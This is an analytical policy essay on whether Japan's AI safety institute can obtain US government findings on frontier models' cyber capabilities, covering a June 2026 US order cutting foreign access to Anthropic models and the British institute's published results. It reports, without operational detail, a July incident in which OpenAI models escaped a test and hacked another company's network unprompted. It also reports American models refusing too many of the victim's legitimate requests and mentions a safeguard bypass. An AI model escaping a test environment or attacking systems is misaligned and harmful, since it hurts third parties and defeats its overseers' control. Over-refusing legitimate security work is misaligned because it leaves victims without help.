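ABC News reports that some critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that the centre could gain influence and perhaps money. Both could be true for Japan. If Kratsios now helps supervise the centre, Japanese officials have a senior contact who knows what the two governments agreed. But his fellow supervisor helped stop the centre's public reports. Japan would find it harder to rely on American results if it suspected that political staff had chosen which ones to share.

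### When Washington shut foreigners out

In June 2026 the US government briefly barred all foreigners from two of the most capable American models. Anthropic had first given Mythos only to a limited group of companies and organisations, which used it to look for security weaknesses. It later released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. On 12 June the government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

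Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to a 3 August letter from five Democratic senators (U.S. Senate, 2026), Mythos returned on 26 June for "a defined set of trusted partners", and the government lifted all the restrictions on 30 June. The Commerce Department had by then reviewed its security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). OpenAI also limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after talks with the administration.

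The dispute also showed how little a developer may learn about an American finding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company had only been told verbally about a way to get around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws. Anthropic considered this a minor problem, though it had a commercial interest in saying so. If J-AISI had asked Anthropic what the US government had found, it would have received a second-hand account from a company that disagreed with the finding.

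For the first two weeks nobody had access, so Japanese customers were no worse off than American ones. After 26 June, whether they were worse off depended on who the trusted partners were, and the senators did not identify them.

On 18 June, during the suspension, the head of the Japanese banks' lobby group warned that banks might have to halt cash machines and online banking if advanced AI became a serious threat, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026). By August, banks were working with Google and Anthropic to use frontier models for cyberdefence, according to Amari's *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (2026). They may not have had access to Mythos, since Anthropic also sells models with fewer restrictions on who can use them. It is also unclear whether any Japanese ministry has used Mythos.

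### Do allies have a formal route?

Britain has a memorandum with the United States on sharing research and model testing, according to Transformer. The joint report on Kimi K3 shows that the two countries' institutions still used this relationship after the halt in June. The United States is therefore less secretive with some foreign governments than with others.

Neither government has made public a comparable arrangement for Japan. The 2025 memorandum does not entitle either institute to the other's results. J-AISI could ask for a finding at one of the Network's meetings, but the Americans could refuse.

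The June order, NIST's May announcement and the letters from Congress do not mention any Japanese request for results. This is weak evidence that Japan never asked, because Japan would probably ask privately, through diplomats or security officials. Intelligence agencies also share classified material with allies without announcing it. This channel may have become more important because cyber testing has shifted towards the NSA, in which case some Japanese defence officials could know more than J-AISI.

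Britain's better access may have as much to do with what it can offer as with its formal agreement. Its institute is much larger than Japan's, and it had already used the 32-step attack to test Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the model, before the joint test of Kimi K3. A country that brings tests and specialists saves the Americans work, whereas Japan would mostly have been asking for access without offering much in return.

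### What Japan can use instead

J-AISI's agreements with Anthropic, from October 2025, and OpenAI, from May 2026, are the most direct substitute. The companies have their own test results as well as whatever the American centre tells them, and they could give J-AISI a model before its release. But they decide what to share, and they cannot pass on classified results. Under the June order, Anthropic could not legally have let Japanese testers use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 while the ban applied, whatever its agreement with J-AISI said, so Japan would have lost its substitute when Washington was most worried about a model.

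The government also plans for J-AISI to evaluate advanced models itself. J-AISI doesn't need permission to test a model already on sale, but the safeguards would usually be on. Its tests would then measure what an ordinary customer can do with the model, which is useful for consumer protection but could badly underestimate what a skilled attacker can do. J-AISI can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. However, the best of these are Chinese, and Kimi K3's results in July were well below those of the leading American models.

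A Japanese company could also supply its own model. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI launched one during the June ban as an alternative to Mythos and Fable. This could reduce Japan's dependence on American products for defence, though Japan would not learn from it what attackers could do with the American models.

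Britain's AISI is now the best source of published results. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises the institute's findings on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. It completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. The institute has also published results for two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

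Transformer notes that the developers' own documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable also list several weaknesses that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. So even before the halt, a Japanese reader could learn more about some American models from British testers than from American ones.

British reports are a limited substitute for American findings. Britain chooses which models to test and when to publish, and it may have to keep American information confidential. Results also go out of date quickly. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps was the best at the time, but by July the leading American models averaged 28.5. The two tests may have differed in detail, but a Japanese official who relied on the spring figure in the summer would probably have underestimated the danger.

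More results may come from the American companies that promised to publish evaluation results when they signed the Paris declaration in November 2026. They can publish their own tests even though the US government did not sign it.

### Secrecy and allied preparation

The United States has understandable reasons for secrecy. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could serve as instructions for an attacker, and a list of ways around the model's safeguards would be worse. Each additional government with access is another possible source of leaks. The NSA also knows a great deal about cyberattacks that it cannot discuss in public but may need to use in its tests. In a letter of 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd accepted much of this reasoning, praising the NSA's expertise and warning that hostile states could steal American technology or tamper with models (U.S. Senate, 2026).

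Budd nevertheless asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that open findings help researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The five Democrats were more concerned about unpredictability, and wrote that foreign governments and companies may turn to Chinese models if they cannot tell when Washington will restrict a model. They asked the administration how it would avoid disrupting access for users in allied countries.

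The senators also described a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. The hacked company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because the American ones refused too many of its requests. A Japanese victim could face the same difficulty, and might not know beforehand that American models were capable of such an attack.

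The case for secrecy is convincing for working attacks and biological weapons, but much weaker for summary results. A Japanese bank that repairs its software once a month needs to know whether a new model can turn a known flaw into an attack within hours, but it does not need the attack itself. In July, the British and American institutes published this kind of summary, giving average scores for American models without explaining how to repeat the break-ins. Washington could send Japan similar summaries in confidence before a model is released, which would give banks and power companies some time to prepare while giving attackers very little help.
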